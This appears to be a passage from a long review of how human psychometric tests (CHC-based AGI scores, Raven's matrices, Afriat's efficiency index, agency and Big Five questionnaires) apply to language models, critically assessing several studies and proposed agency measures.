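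On the hard version in text, five of the ten models scored 0.98 or more, about the same as people with the record. Most models did far worse with pictures. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 0.87 to 0.005, and on average 127 of its 144 guesses either named a box that didn't exist or gave no usable answer. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But the weaker models' errors suggest a more basic problem, that they couldn't read the grid, because they could manipulate the same information quite well when it came as text.

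Whether GPT-5 outscores people on Raven's matrices depends on the format. Psychologists use these puzzles, three-by-three grids with one cell missing, as a standard measure of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. On a multiple-choice text version made of letters, digits and symbols, nine people scored 43% and GPT-5 scored 54%. On picture versions, people in an earlier study averaged 81%, while GPT-5 scored 28% and the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 49%. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence because it is by definition independent of format, but defining the ability that way doesn't guarantee that a particular test measures it.

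In the third test, Wisconsin card sorting, the player must match cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. Each rule ends after five correct matches in a row, and people needed between six and seven guesses per rule. Models came closest to people on this test.

The combined NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but with ten models, the margin of error runs from about 0.50 to 0.97. Scores on the picture matrices correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract puzzles, but this figure comes from six models. One of them scored three times as high on ARC-AGI-2 as any other, and without it the correlation drops to about 0.65.

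### A checklist from human psychology

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is the most widely used map of human cognitive abilities. It came out of a century of factor analyses. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes its three levels. The general factor, g, is at the top. Below it are 16 broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, knowledge, visual processing and short-term memory. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction. The broad abilities are group factors like those later psychologists added to Spearman's g.

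*A Definition of AGI* turns this map into a score out of 100. Its lead author is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, the psychologist who combined Carroll's work with Cattell and Horn's. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They leave out bodily abilities such as touch and movement and split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which gives ten domains worth 10% each. Each domain's 10% is divided among narrow abilities. Reasoning, for example, gives 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and for understanding what others believe, and 1% each for planning and for adapting to hidden rules.

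| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

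A third of the 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Another 17 points come from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't change. Neither model could learn something new and recall it the next day, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia.

The scores are less exact than the table suggests. The framework describes tasks but leaves scoring to whoever applies it, so two graders can disagree. GPT-5 scores zero for adapting to hidden rules, yet the framework's example of that ability is Wisconsin card sorting, the test on which Haznitrama and colleagues found models closest to people. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% means mastery of everything tested, from calculus to art history to musical rhythm. A typical graduate, like most adults, would score well below that.

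### Opposite weaknesses, same total

Suppose that two imaginary models get these marks:

| | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, memory storage, memory retrieval | Reasoning, working memory, vision, hearing, speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% each | 2% each | 60% |
| Model B | 2% each | 10% each | 60% |

Models A and B suit different jobs. Model A has broad knowledge and retains what people tell it, but it can barely handle unfamiliar problems or charts. Model B is fast and good at perception, but it has very little knowledge and retains nothing from a morning meeting by the afternoon.

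Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model could score 90% in total with 0% on memory storage and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. A total score hides less about a person, because human abilities correlate and profiles this uneven are rare.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that a plain average makes systems with severe gaps look competent. An average that gives uneven profiles lower scores would partly fix this. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten marks and takes the tenth root. An imaginary model with 6 out of 10 in every domain keeps its 60%, while Model A drops to √(10 × 2) = 4.5 out of 10, or 45%. Model B also drops to 45%, because its profile contains the same ten numbers as Model A's in a different order, and any formula that treats the domains alike gives both models the same score.

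### Do human categories fit machines?

Hendrycks and colleagues use a human template because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They also want to identify missing abilities, which workarounds can often hide on broad tasks. For example, developers make up for poor long-term memory by giving a model a huge context window, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on work that builds up over days or weeks.

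However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that validating a test on people can't show that the adapted items measure the same property in machines. CHC's divisions between abilities also come from correlations among people. Reasoning and knowledge count as separate abilities because a person's level in one only partly predicts their level in the other. In machines the divisions could fall elsewhere, for instance between text and pictures, as NeuroCognition's results suggest.

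Researchers have partly tested whether models' abilities divide the way human abilities do. Ilić and Gignac expected benchmark scores to show four group factors matching Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) abilities, but they did not find that structure. CogBattery's groups come from laboratory traditions instead, and they didn't clearly beat random groupings. Neither result rules out human-like divisions in a better set of tests, but nobody has found them in models so far.

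How much this matters depends on what the checklist is for. A human list is the right one for testing whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, because that question is about human abilities. A model that can't recall yesterday's conversation lacks an ability people have, whichever domain that ability is assigned to. But Hendrycks and colleagues also use the list for diagnosis. They compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, and they treat the ten domains as the parts. Diagnosis requires evidence that the domains are parts of the AI system, and human data can't provide it.

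### The "catastrophic paradox"

The most sweeping criticism of using CHC for AI is Reddy's (2025) *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*. Reddy gave language models questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and marked each answer twice, once by requiring an exact match with the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The two sets of marks correlated at only 0.175, and Reddy concludes that human frameworks are fundamentally incompatible with these systems.

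The data can't support that, because the paper contradicts itself on its central result. The abstract reports exact-match accuracy "approaching zero" on knowledge questions, then 100% for every model in the next sentence. The results table also gives 100% for exact match, with judge's marks from 25% to 62%. The worked example shows the reverse pattern. A model answers that the capital of France is Paris, adds a few more words, and gets 0 for exact match and full marks from the judge. The instructions to the judge also award 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers, which may be a misprint.

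Reddy calculates that eight models would all get perfect scores by chance about once in 10¹²⁰ tries, and takes this as proof that the framework is absurd. The calculation assumes that each model answers by tossing a coin. A fault in the scoring program much more likely explains perfect marks on answers that the judge mostly rejected. These constant scores also lower the overall correlation. On reasoning questions alone, the two methods correlated at 0.685.

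The IQ scores are no better. The formula is

IQ = 100 + 15 × (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

so it needs a group of people who took the same test, and Reddy doesn't describe one. GPT-5 got higher marks from the judge than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four areas, yet its IQ is 100 and Gemini's is 121.4. By a second method, Gemini's IQ is 80.7. Four of the eight models land on exactly 85, 100 or 115, which would be a strange coincidence if these figures came from real test scores.

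Reddy adds that the paradox is stronger in better models, but the index behind this claim multiplies the gap between the two marks by IQ, so a high IQ raises it automatically. Before that multiplication, GPT-5 has the largest gap, and its IQ is in the middle of the table. Reddy's warning that exact matching penalizes wordy answers is still useful, but exact matching would penalize a wordy person in the same way, and a better marking scheme fixes the problem. Human categories may still be wrong for machines, but this paper adds almost no support for that view.

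### Successors in 2026

Newer frameworks show how much a total depends on the choice of domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but keeps only five domains, and it gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out:

generality = 0.5 × average of four cognitive domains + 0.5 × sensorimotor ability

The four are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A rough conversion can use GPT-5's percentages of the available marks for mathematics (100%), reasoning (70%), vision (40%), and reading and writing (100%), which average 77.5%. With a zero for sensorimotor ability, the total is 39%, compared with 57% for the same model in *A Definition of AGI*.

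*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes ten faculties drawn from across psychology and neuroscience, and does not combine them into a total score. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 factor analysis of 29 models, but the ten faculties come from research on people.

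Their protocol fixes several weaknesses of the earlier work. An outside party would check the tasks and the results, and the tasks would stay private so developers can't train models on them. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same access to tools. Each system would then get a profile showing what percentage of those people it beats on each faculty.

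The two frameworks differ on what should count as the machine's own ability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, however it gets its answers. A model that searches its own saved notes could do well on memory in their profile, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion. The DeepMind researchers themselves point out that testing the whole system is like deciding that people become more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator. They also measure speed separately from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and the network, whereas in *A Definition of AGI* speed makes up a tenth of the score.

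A human sample makes the comparison fairer, but a system could still reach the top percentile on digit span by copying the digits. Percentiles can also exaggerate small gaps. People scored 98% on CogBattery's false-belief stories, so a model that scored 90% would probably rank below most of them. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have processes people lack, which a list based on human cognition would omit.

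Most of the tests don't exist yet. The researchers found large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to design new ones. The framework makes a testable prediction that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. Testing this would require measured profiles of real systems, and the three profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

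## Consistency of choice as an agency measure tested on people first

A new measure of agency lacks the decades of results from people that digit span and card sorting have. Researchers also can't check it against an AI system, because there is none whose degree of agency everyone accepts. They can instead try it on people first.

### The human-variation check

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the measure exactly enough that two researchers would give the same person the same score.
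2. Find people who differ in agency, judging by evidence that doesn't come from the measure.
3. Score them all.
4. See whether the people with more agency on the independent evidence also get higher scores.

One possible measure of agency is how long someone keeps working on a puzzle that has no solution. To test it, researchers could give the puzzle to a hundred employees and ask their managers which of them see projects through without reminders. If those employees gave up sooner than the rest, the measure would be flawed. They might have worked out that the puzzle was impossible, in which case a hard but solvable puzzle would be a better test. Testing the measure on people first could let researchers fix such a flaw before a regulator adopts the measure for AI.

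Psychologists do much the same in known-groups validation. They might give a new depression questionnaire to people with and without a diagnosis of depression, and check that the first group scores higher. This works because a clinician can diagnose depression without the questionnaire. Agency has no such independent diagnosis, and the evidence for it in people's lives depends heavily on money, health and luck. Someone with rich parents can start a company more easily, while someone who has nursed a sick relative for ten years may have pursued one goal with great persistence but have little to show an employer.

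### The efficiency index

Consistent choice has the most precise measure of any sense of "agency", because economists have studied it for decades as a sign that choices serve a stable goal.

Take a shopper who has 10 euros a week to spend on apples and pears:

| | Apple price | Pear price | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 |
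| Week 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and had 2 euros left for more fruit. Choosing the week 1 basket anyway implies that it is better. In week 2 the shopper did the reverse, which implies that the week 2 basket is better. As long as more fruit is always better, no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both choices. The shopper also wasted 4 euros, because the two baskets cost 20 euros in total and would have cost 16 if the shopper had bought each in the other week.

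The efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat proposed in 1972, measures how serious such conflicts are. It treats a choice as evidence of a preference only if

cost of the rejected basket ≤ e × amount spent

The index is the largest e, from 0 to 1, at which no conflict remains. When e is 1, both choices count because 8 is less than 10, and they conflict. When e is 0.8, the right-hand side is 8, the same as the cost of the rejected basket. The shopper could then be indifferent between the two baskets, so the conflict disappears and the index is 0.8. Conflicts can also involve a chain of choices, as when someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

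A score of 1 means that some utility function, sensible or not, explains every choice. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the chooser likes more.

### Consistency and wealth in the Netherlands

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured the index in 1,182 adults from an online panel representative of the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts with different prices. The computer picked one account at random with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end it paid out one round at 25 cents a point. Putting everything into the cheaper account was a gamble, while putting equal amounts in both guaranteed the same payment whichever account was picked.

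The average score was 0.881. Scores were 2.6 percentage points lower among people with less education, 3.3 points lower among people with low incomes, 5.1 points lower among older people than younger ones, and 2.4 points lower among women than men. In an earlier laboratory version, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 rounds and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

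The gaps between groups are small compared with the differences within them. The study's wealth results imply that a standard deviation of the index is about 0.13, so the education gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the more educated group would score higher than one from the less educated group about 56% of the time. Group averages can therefore pass a human-variation check even when the measure provides little information about any particular person.

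Choi and colleagues chose wealth as their main test because it results from many decisions in different settings. In their main analysis of 517 households, they scored the person who handled the household's finances. A score one standard deviation higher went with 18% more household wealth, after adjustment for income, education, occupation and family structure. Other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%, the range they also report in their 2014 article. Adjusting for past income, attitude to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan hardly changed the result.

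That is more than most laboratory measures achieve, but wealth is a narrow outcome. It is better evidence of sound financial decisions than of agency in general. A nurse who organises a successful strike shows agency but may have no wealth. Choi and colleagues themselves interpret the index as a measure of decision-making ability. Wealth could also be partly a cause of consistency, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between investments.

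Some of their other results suggest that the index partly measures cognitive ability. In 467 people, it correlated at 0.193 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three questions with tempting wrong answers. A separate experiment on the same panel had estimated how often each person chose at random instead of by preference. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, the efficiency index correlated with that estimate at only 0.178. If the index measured a stable trait of consistency, one would expect it to correlate much more strongly with another measure of consistency than with a short reasoning test. Noise in all three measures probably lowers both correlations, but these results give little reason to think that the index identifies a trait distinct from reasoning.

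The age gap, the largest of the four, supports the same conclusion. Older people also tend to do worse on several cognitive tests, but there is no obvious reason to think they have less agency.

### Perfect scores without a sensible goal

A person who puts all the points into the first account in every round scores a perfect 1, because someone who wanted as many points as possible in the first account and didn't care about the second would choose the same way. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so in many rounds this person is buying the more expensive points for no benefit. In the Dutch study, 29 people almost always chose the same end of the budget line.

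To catch such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two prices swapped and the two amounts swapped. Since the accounts pay with equal probability, a careful chooser should treat them alike, so the mirror images shouldn't create new conflicts. The two shopping trips above are mirror images, so someone who put 2 points into an account priced at 1 and 4 points into an account priced at 2 would score 0.8 from that choice alone. Combining the original and mirrored choices lowered the Dutch panel's average score from 0.881 to 0.733. The stricter score did not clearly improve predictions of wealth, though the estimate was imprecise.

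The ordinary index works reasonably well for people despite this loophole because few of them follow such a rigid rule. Most conflicts come from miscalculation, careless mouse movements or preferences that shift between rounds, and avoiding them for 25 rounds takes some attention and skill. A computer program can avoid them with a single line of code that always picks the first account, so its perfect score wouldn't be evidence about its goals. The measure fails here because the program doesn't face the constraints that make consistency difficult for people.

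Outside an experiment, it is unclear what would count as inconsistent. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* notes that every policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is optimal for some reward function. The shopper with the 0.8 score is perfectly consistent if we suppose that people can want pears more in weeks when pears are expensive. The experiments avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the amounts of two goods. An AI agent working for hours on a company's software has no such short list of things to care about. The paper deals with the problem by favouring simple reward functions, but researchers must then decide how simple a goal has to be before it counts.

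Some measures of coherence don't use choices. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) used people's judgements of how coherently animals, people, organisations and machines behave, and Anthropic calculates how much of a model's error comes from variation between its answers.

### GPT-3.5 on the same test

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT, and to 347 people from a representative American sample. The test had four sets of 25 decisions about how to spend 100 points on two goods, with a different pair of goods in each set. The pairs were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The model did each set 100 times. To check that the test was hard to pass by luck, Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked at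 random, and 99.9% of them contradicted themselves at least once.

In one variation, they changed the price information from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left every possible purchase the same. In the other, the model had to choose from eleven listed options instead of naming its own amounts.

| Average efficiency index | People, standard version | GPT-3.5, standard version | GPT-3.5, reworded prices | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
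|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

On the standard version, the model was more consistent than people in all four sets. If the index measured agency equally well in people and the model, GPT-3.5 would have had more agency than the average American, which hardly anyone would accept. The model's high scores also depended heavily on how the prices were worded. With the reworded prices, its average for sharing fell from 0.997 to 0.698, and 88% of its runs scored below 0.9. People's scores also fell in both variations, but by less.

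Rewording the prices also changed how the model responded to them. A sensible buyer buys relatively less of a good when it becomes relatively more expensive. Chen and colleagues measured this with a correlation, where −1 means the buyer always responds in that direction. On the standard version, the model averaged between −0.95 and −0.99, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. With reworded prices, its averages ranged from −0.50 to +0.27. Its average was positive in the sharing task, which means it tended to buy relatively more of whatever had become more expensive.

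The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for the model from the standard version are also suspicious. They were nearly the same in all four sets, and it would be strange to have the same attitude to meat and tomatoes as to oneself and a stranger. In these estimates, α is the weight on the first good, and ρ describes how readily the chooser swaps one good for the other as prices change. Across the four sets, the model's α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and its ρ between 0.47 and 0.52. For people, α ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 and ρ from 0.33 to 0.98.

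A simple rule would produce almost exactly these numbers. If α and ρ are both 0.5, the best way to spend the points is in proportion to how many units each point buys. When a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 unit of tomatoes, that means spending two thirds of the points on meat and one third on tomatoes. The standard wording states those quantities in the question, so a model could get a nearly perfect score by splitting its points in the same ratio. If it did the same with the reworded prices, it would buy equal amounts of both goods whatever they cost. That is roughly what happened, although the choices were too erratic for one rule to explain them all.

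Chen and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but they suggest that the model relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for the reworded prices and "all or nothing" for the listed options. Under either explanation, the high scores came from a response pattern that suited one version of the question.

The model's scores also stayed about the same when it was instructed to act as, for instance, a young child or an elderly person, although age and education affect people's scores. Its 100 runs all came from one system, so they can't show whether the index sorts AI systems by agency. Testing that would require many different models and independent evidence of how much agency each has.

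GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models may be much less sensitive to how a price is worded. Better scores wouldn't fix the measure, though. A model that can do the arithmetic can follow any consistent rule it is given, even a pointless one, so its score would mostly show that it can calculate. A more informative test would hide the choices inside ordinary work. An agent could order supplies, schedule jobs and pick contractors over several weeks without being told that anyone was comparing its decisions. If the same priorities explained its choices in all three kinds of work, even when the wording changed, that would be better evidence of a stable goal than answers to 25 consecutive questions about meat and tomatoes.

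### What a pass or a failure tells us

The efficiency index more or less passes the human-variation check but gives a misleading result for a machine. Passing shows that the measure sorts people in the expected direction, but the link between any proxy and the trait it stands for may exist only in people.

Passing the check in people is still some evidence that a measure works on AI systems. To use invented numbers, suppose that half of all proposed agency measures work on AI systems, and that 80% of those would pass. Suppose also that 60% of the measures that don't work on AI systems would pass, because they do work on people. Out of 100 measures, 40 that work on AI systems and 30 that don't would pass. The chance that a measure works on AI systems would therefore rise from 50% to 57% (40/70) after a pass and fall to 33% (10/30) after a failure. A failure changes the chance more than a pass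 does, so the check is better at ruling measures out than at confirming them. The check is more useful if measures that work on AI systems nearly always work on people too, and less useful if machine agency is very different from ours.

Failure is also ambiguous, because people may not differ enough in agency for a good measure to show it. Imagine a group of very varied agents, from simple programs to people, in which a measure correlates at 0.8 with true agency. Put agency on a scale where its standard deviation is 1, so that

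score = 0.8 × agency + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Now test the measure only on people, and suppose that their agency varies a fifth as much. The part of the score that comes from agency then has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, while the noise stays at 0.6. The correlation becomes

0.16 / √(0.16² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.26

The measure is as accurate as before, but among people most of the variation in scores is noise. A study of 10 people would usually detect a correlation of 0.8. Detecting a correlation of 0.26 as reliably would take about 115 people, and a study of 30 would miss it about 70% of the time.

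Nobody knows how much narrower the human range is, so a fifth is only an illustration. A narrow range may not explain every failure, however. Researchers can widen the range by including people with apathy, a severe loss of motivation that sometimes follows a stroke, and people who have repeatedly started and finished ambitious projects. If a measure can't separate those two groups, there is little reason to think it measures agency in anyone. But success with such extreme groups would exaggerate how well the measure ranks ordinary people. A stroke can also damage memory and attention, so researchers need to choose patients whose other abilities are largely intact.

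Sometimes a failure shows that the definition is wrong. If people who achieve difficult long-term goals turn out to be inconsistent in small choices about money, then perhaps consistency in small choices isn't part of agency. A supporter of the definition could fairly reply that AI agency is a different quality and needn't match the human one. But the supporter can then no longer rely on the human evidence and needs another reason to call the quality agency.

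### Other dimensions of agency

Consistency is at most one part of agency. A list from the AI safety literature divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree. Researchers could try to score people on all six, though some would be much easier to test than others.

| Trait | A possible test for people | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that one's own behaviour affects the world | Simple questions about the effects of one's actions | Nearly every adult would pass |
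| Planning: considering many courses of action, including long ones | Puzzles that require working out several moves ahead | Very similar to an intelligence test |
| Consequentialism: choosing plans by their outcomes | Dilemmas that set a good outcome against a promise | Keeping a promise doesn't show a lack of agency |
| Scale: taking account of distant and long-term effects | A choice between money now and more money later | Poorer people may need the money now |
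| Coherence: working as a unified whole towards one plan | Whether someone's goals and actions still match after a year | Good reasons to change a goal look like incoherence |
| Flexibility: adapting plans when circumstances change | Card sorting with rules that change without warning | Depends heavily on reasoning |

Planning, coherence and flexibility are the best candidates for this check, since people clearly differ in them and there is other evidence about who has more of them. For example, Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which planning ability helped to explain differences in wealth. The check can't assess self-awareness in this minimal sense, because people hardly differ in it. Self-awareness may still be one of the most useful traits for distinguishing one AI system from another, since a system could have a detailed model of the world that leaves out the system itself.

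Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a shorter list for agents built on large language models. They want regulators to test an agent's level of agency before release, set limits for particular industries and ban systems above a certain level. Insurers could also charge more for agents with more agency. Their three dimensions are:

- preference rigidity, which is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks;
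- independent operation, which is how far it can proceed without asking for human guidance;
- goal persistence, which is how well it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles.

Researchers could test people on all three. For independent operation, they could give new employees an incomplete brief and count the questions each one asks before starting. An employee might ask few questions out of confidence or carelessness, so researchers would also have to judge the quality of the work. For persistence, they could follow people who had set a goal for the year and separate those who gave up from those who stopped for a good reason.

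One of Boddy and Joseph's examples of preference rigidity is favouring certain approaches to a problem whatever the immediate task requires. A cook who thickens every sauce with flour, even when the recipe needs something else, is rigid in this sense. The same cook would score lower for flexibility on the list of six traits, so the habit counts towards agency on one list and against it on the other. A human-variation check could help decide between them. If people with plenty of agency tend to keep their goals and change their methods, preference rigidity should cover only goals.

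The check can't assess the instrument that Boddy and Joseph actually propose, because it doesn't score behaviour. They would run a model through scenarios that involve, say, persistence, and train a probe, a simple formula that estimates the trait from the numbers inside the model. To change the trait, they would add a pattern to those numbers:

new internal state = old internal state + α × direction for persistence

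A controller would adjust α until a second probe showed the level the user had set on an "agency slider". Researchers can't try the probe on people first, because people have no corresponding internal numbers. With people, they could only check that the scenarios used to train the probe sort them sensibly. They would then have to test separately whether the probe tracks a model's behaviour in new situations. Boddy and Joseph present the sliders as a hypothesis and report no experiments.

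### Separating agency from intelligence

Boddy and Joseph describe agency as independent of intelligence and criticise existing agent benchmarks for mixing the two, since completing a task requires both. Their own definitions also mix them. They define independent operation to include making reasonable assumptions from context, and goal persistence to include adapting one's strategy when the first attempt fails. Both require reasoning. An agent that keeps retrying the same broken command is persistent in the everyday sense but would do badly on their definition of goal persistence. The list of six traits has the same problem because it includes planning and flexibility.

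Chai and Railton give a reason to doubt that intelligence and agency can be cleanly separated. They argue that intelligence developed in nature because agency gave living things advantages in learning and problem-solving. Solving a problem usually means finding and starting on the necessary sub-goals, which is also part of acting as an agent. Still, a common history doesn't mean that the two always go together now. Many clever people rarely start anything on their own, and a system that only answers questions could become very knowledgeable without pursuing any goal of its own.

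If researchers also measure intelligence, the human-variation check can test whether an agency score measures something separate from it. Suppose that a new agency score correlates at 0.30 with managers' reports of initiative, and that intelligence correlates at 0.5 with the agency score and at 0.6 with the reports. Intelligence alone would then produce a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Among people of equal intelligence, the agency score would be unrelated to initiative, so it would have passed the check only because it reflects intelligence.

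Choi and colleagues partly carried out this test. The link between consistency and wealth weakened somewhat when they adjusted for scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but it remained. That test has only three questions, which makes it a very rough measure of cognitive ability, and many households had no score, so a fuller intelligence test might explain more of the link. A better test of an agency measure would compare people with similar scores on a broad intelligence test but very different records of setting and achieving goals.

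AI researchers could go further, because they can change one thing about a model and keep the rest the same. If Boddy and Joseph's slider for persistence worked, researchers could turn it up and test the model on short reasoning questions and on long projects with many setbacks. If only its project results improved, that would suggest that persistence can vary separately from reasoning in that model. If its reasoning scores rose just as much, the slider would be changing something broader than persistence.

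## Agency and personality questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have given language models many of the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure agency and other traits, including extraversion and racism. Anything that fills in a questionnaire gets a score, so researchers need separate evidence that a model's score means what a person's would.

### Agency as a personality trait

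*The Assessment and Heritability of a Brief Measure of Agency* (Junkins, Briley and Derringer, 2025) used data from Midlife in the United States, a survey of several thousand American adults in 1995 and 1996. Participants rated how well each of 30 adjectives described them, from "not at all" to "a lot". A few adjectives about assertiveness and dominance form the agency scale. The others measure the Big Five, the broad traits used in most personality research (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

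Among the 5,194 participants outside the survey's twin sample, agency correlated at 0.51 with extraversion and 0.52 with openness. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation with extraversion to about 0.65. The Big Five together accounted for about 41% of the variance in agency. Measurement error probably makes up at least a third of the remaining 59%, so not all of that remainder is unique to agency.

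In a separate sample of 1,914 twins, agency scores had a heritability of 44%, meaning that genetic differences account for 44% of the variation in scores among these people. Researchers estimate this from how much more alike identical twins are than fraternal twins, since identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half. A heritability of 44% is typical of personality traits and suggests that the scale measures something lasting about a person, but it doesn't show what that is.

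Junkins and colleagues describe the trait as "self-focused dominance", which is very different from the capacity to pursue goals. Someone who dominates every meeting and never finishes a project might score higher than a botanist who quietly spends thirty years cataloguing the plants of one valley. The correlations are consistent with this distinction. Conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and responsible, sounds closest to persistence but correlates with agency at only 0.24, or about 0.36 after correction for error. Among people who are alike on the other Big Five traits, the less agreeable ones score higher for agency.

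The scale has some connection with goals, since it correlates at 0.36 with "generativity", the wish to contribute something lasting to the world. But participants reported their own generativity too, and the study did not record whether they achieved any of their goals. The name "agency" is also partly a convention, since psychologists have measured agency with questionnaires first written to measure masculinity, without changing the questions.

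An agency scale like this could pass the human-variation check, since earlier research links agency to career success. A model's answers would still be hard to interpret. A person can judge whether "assertive" fits by remembering many past conversations, but a language model answering in a new conversation usually has no record of its others. Its answer can be accurate only if training made its self-descriptions match its behaviour.

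### Factors, loadings and intercepts

To test measurement invariance between two groups, psychologists first check that the items form the same factors in both, and only then compare loadings and intercepts. They do this even for very similar groups. Junkins and colleagues ran these tests on men and women before reporting that men scored slightly higher on agency.

Dorner, Samadi and colleagues tried to apply these steps to language models in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* (2023). They gave the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. A model tends to give the same answers every time, which leaves no variation to analyse, so they told each model to answer as 100 different characters, including a vegan who worked in marketing and practised yoga daily.

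In people, the 60 items form five groups, one for each trait, and opposite items such as "reserved" and "outgoing" load in opposite directions. None of the models produced the five groups, and only GPT-4 partly separated items from their opposites. Dorner and colleagues then fitted the structure that psychologists expect in people, in which each trait has three subscales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy for extraversion. The comparative fit index measures how well such a structure reproduces the correlations between items, and psychologists usually look for at least 0.95.

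| | Internal consistency (alpha) | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The fit for people is also below 0.95, but adding a factor for the general tendency to agree makes it acceptable or very nearly so. For the language models, the calculation with that factor never reached a solution.

Alpha alone would not have revealed the problem. It is high when the items of a scale correlate strongly with one another, and researchers often treat 0.7 as good enough. But if a single quality, such as how pleasant a character sounds, determined all 60 answers, every scale would have a high alpha even though the questionnaire no longer distinguished five traits.

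Testing for equal loadings makes sense only if both groups have the same factors, so Dorner and colleagues did not go on to test for them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with several of the same researchers, informally compares the loadings for one item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. The item's loading on openness was 0.60 in people and 0.25 in GPT-4, so openness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The comparison is limited because the human figure describes differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 figure describes differences between 100 runs of one model.

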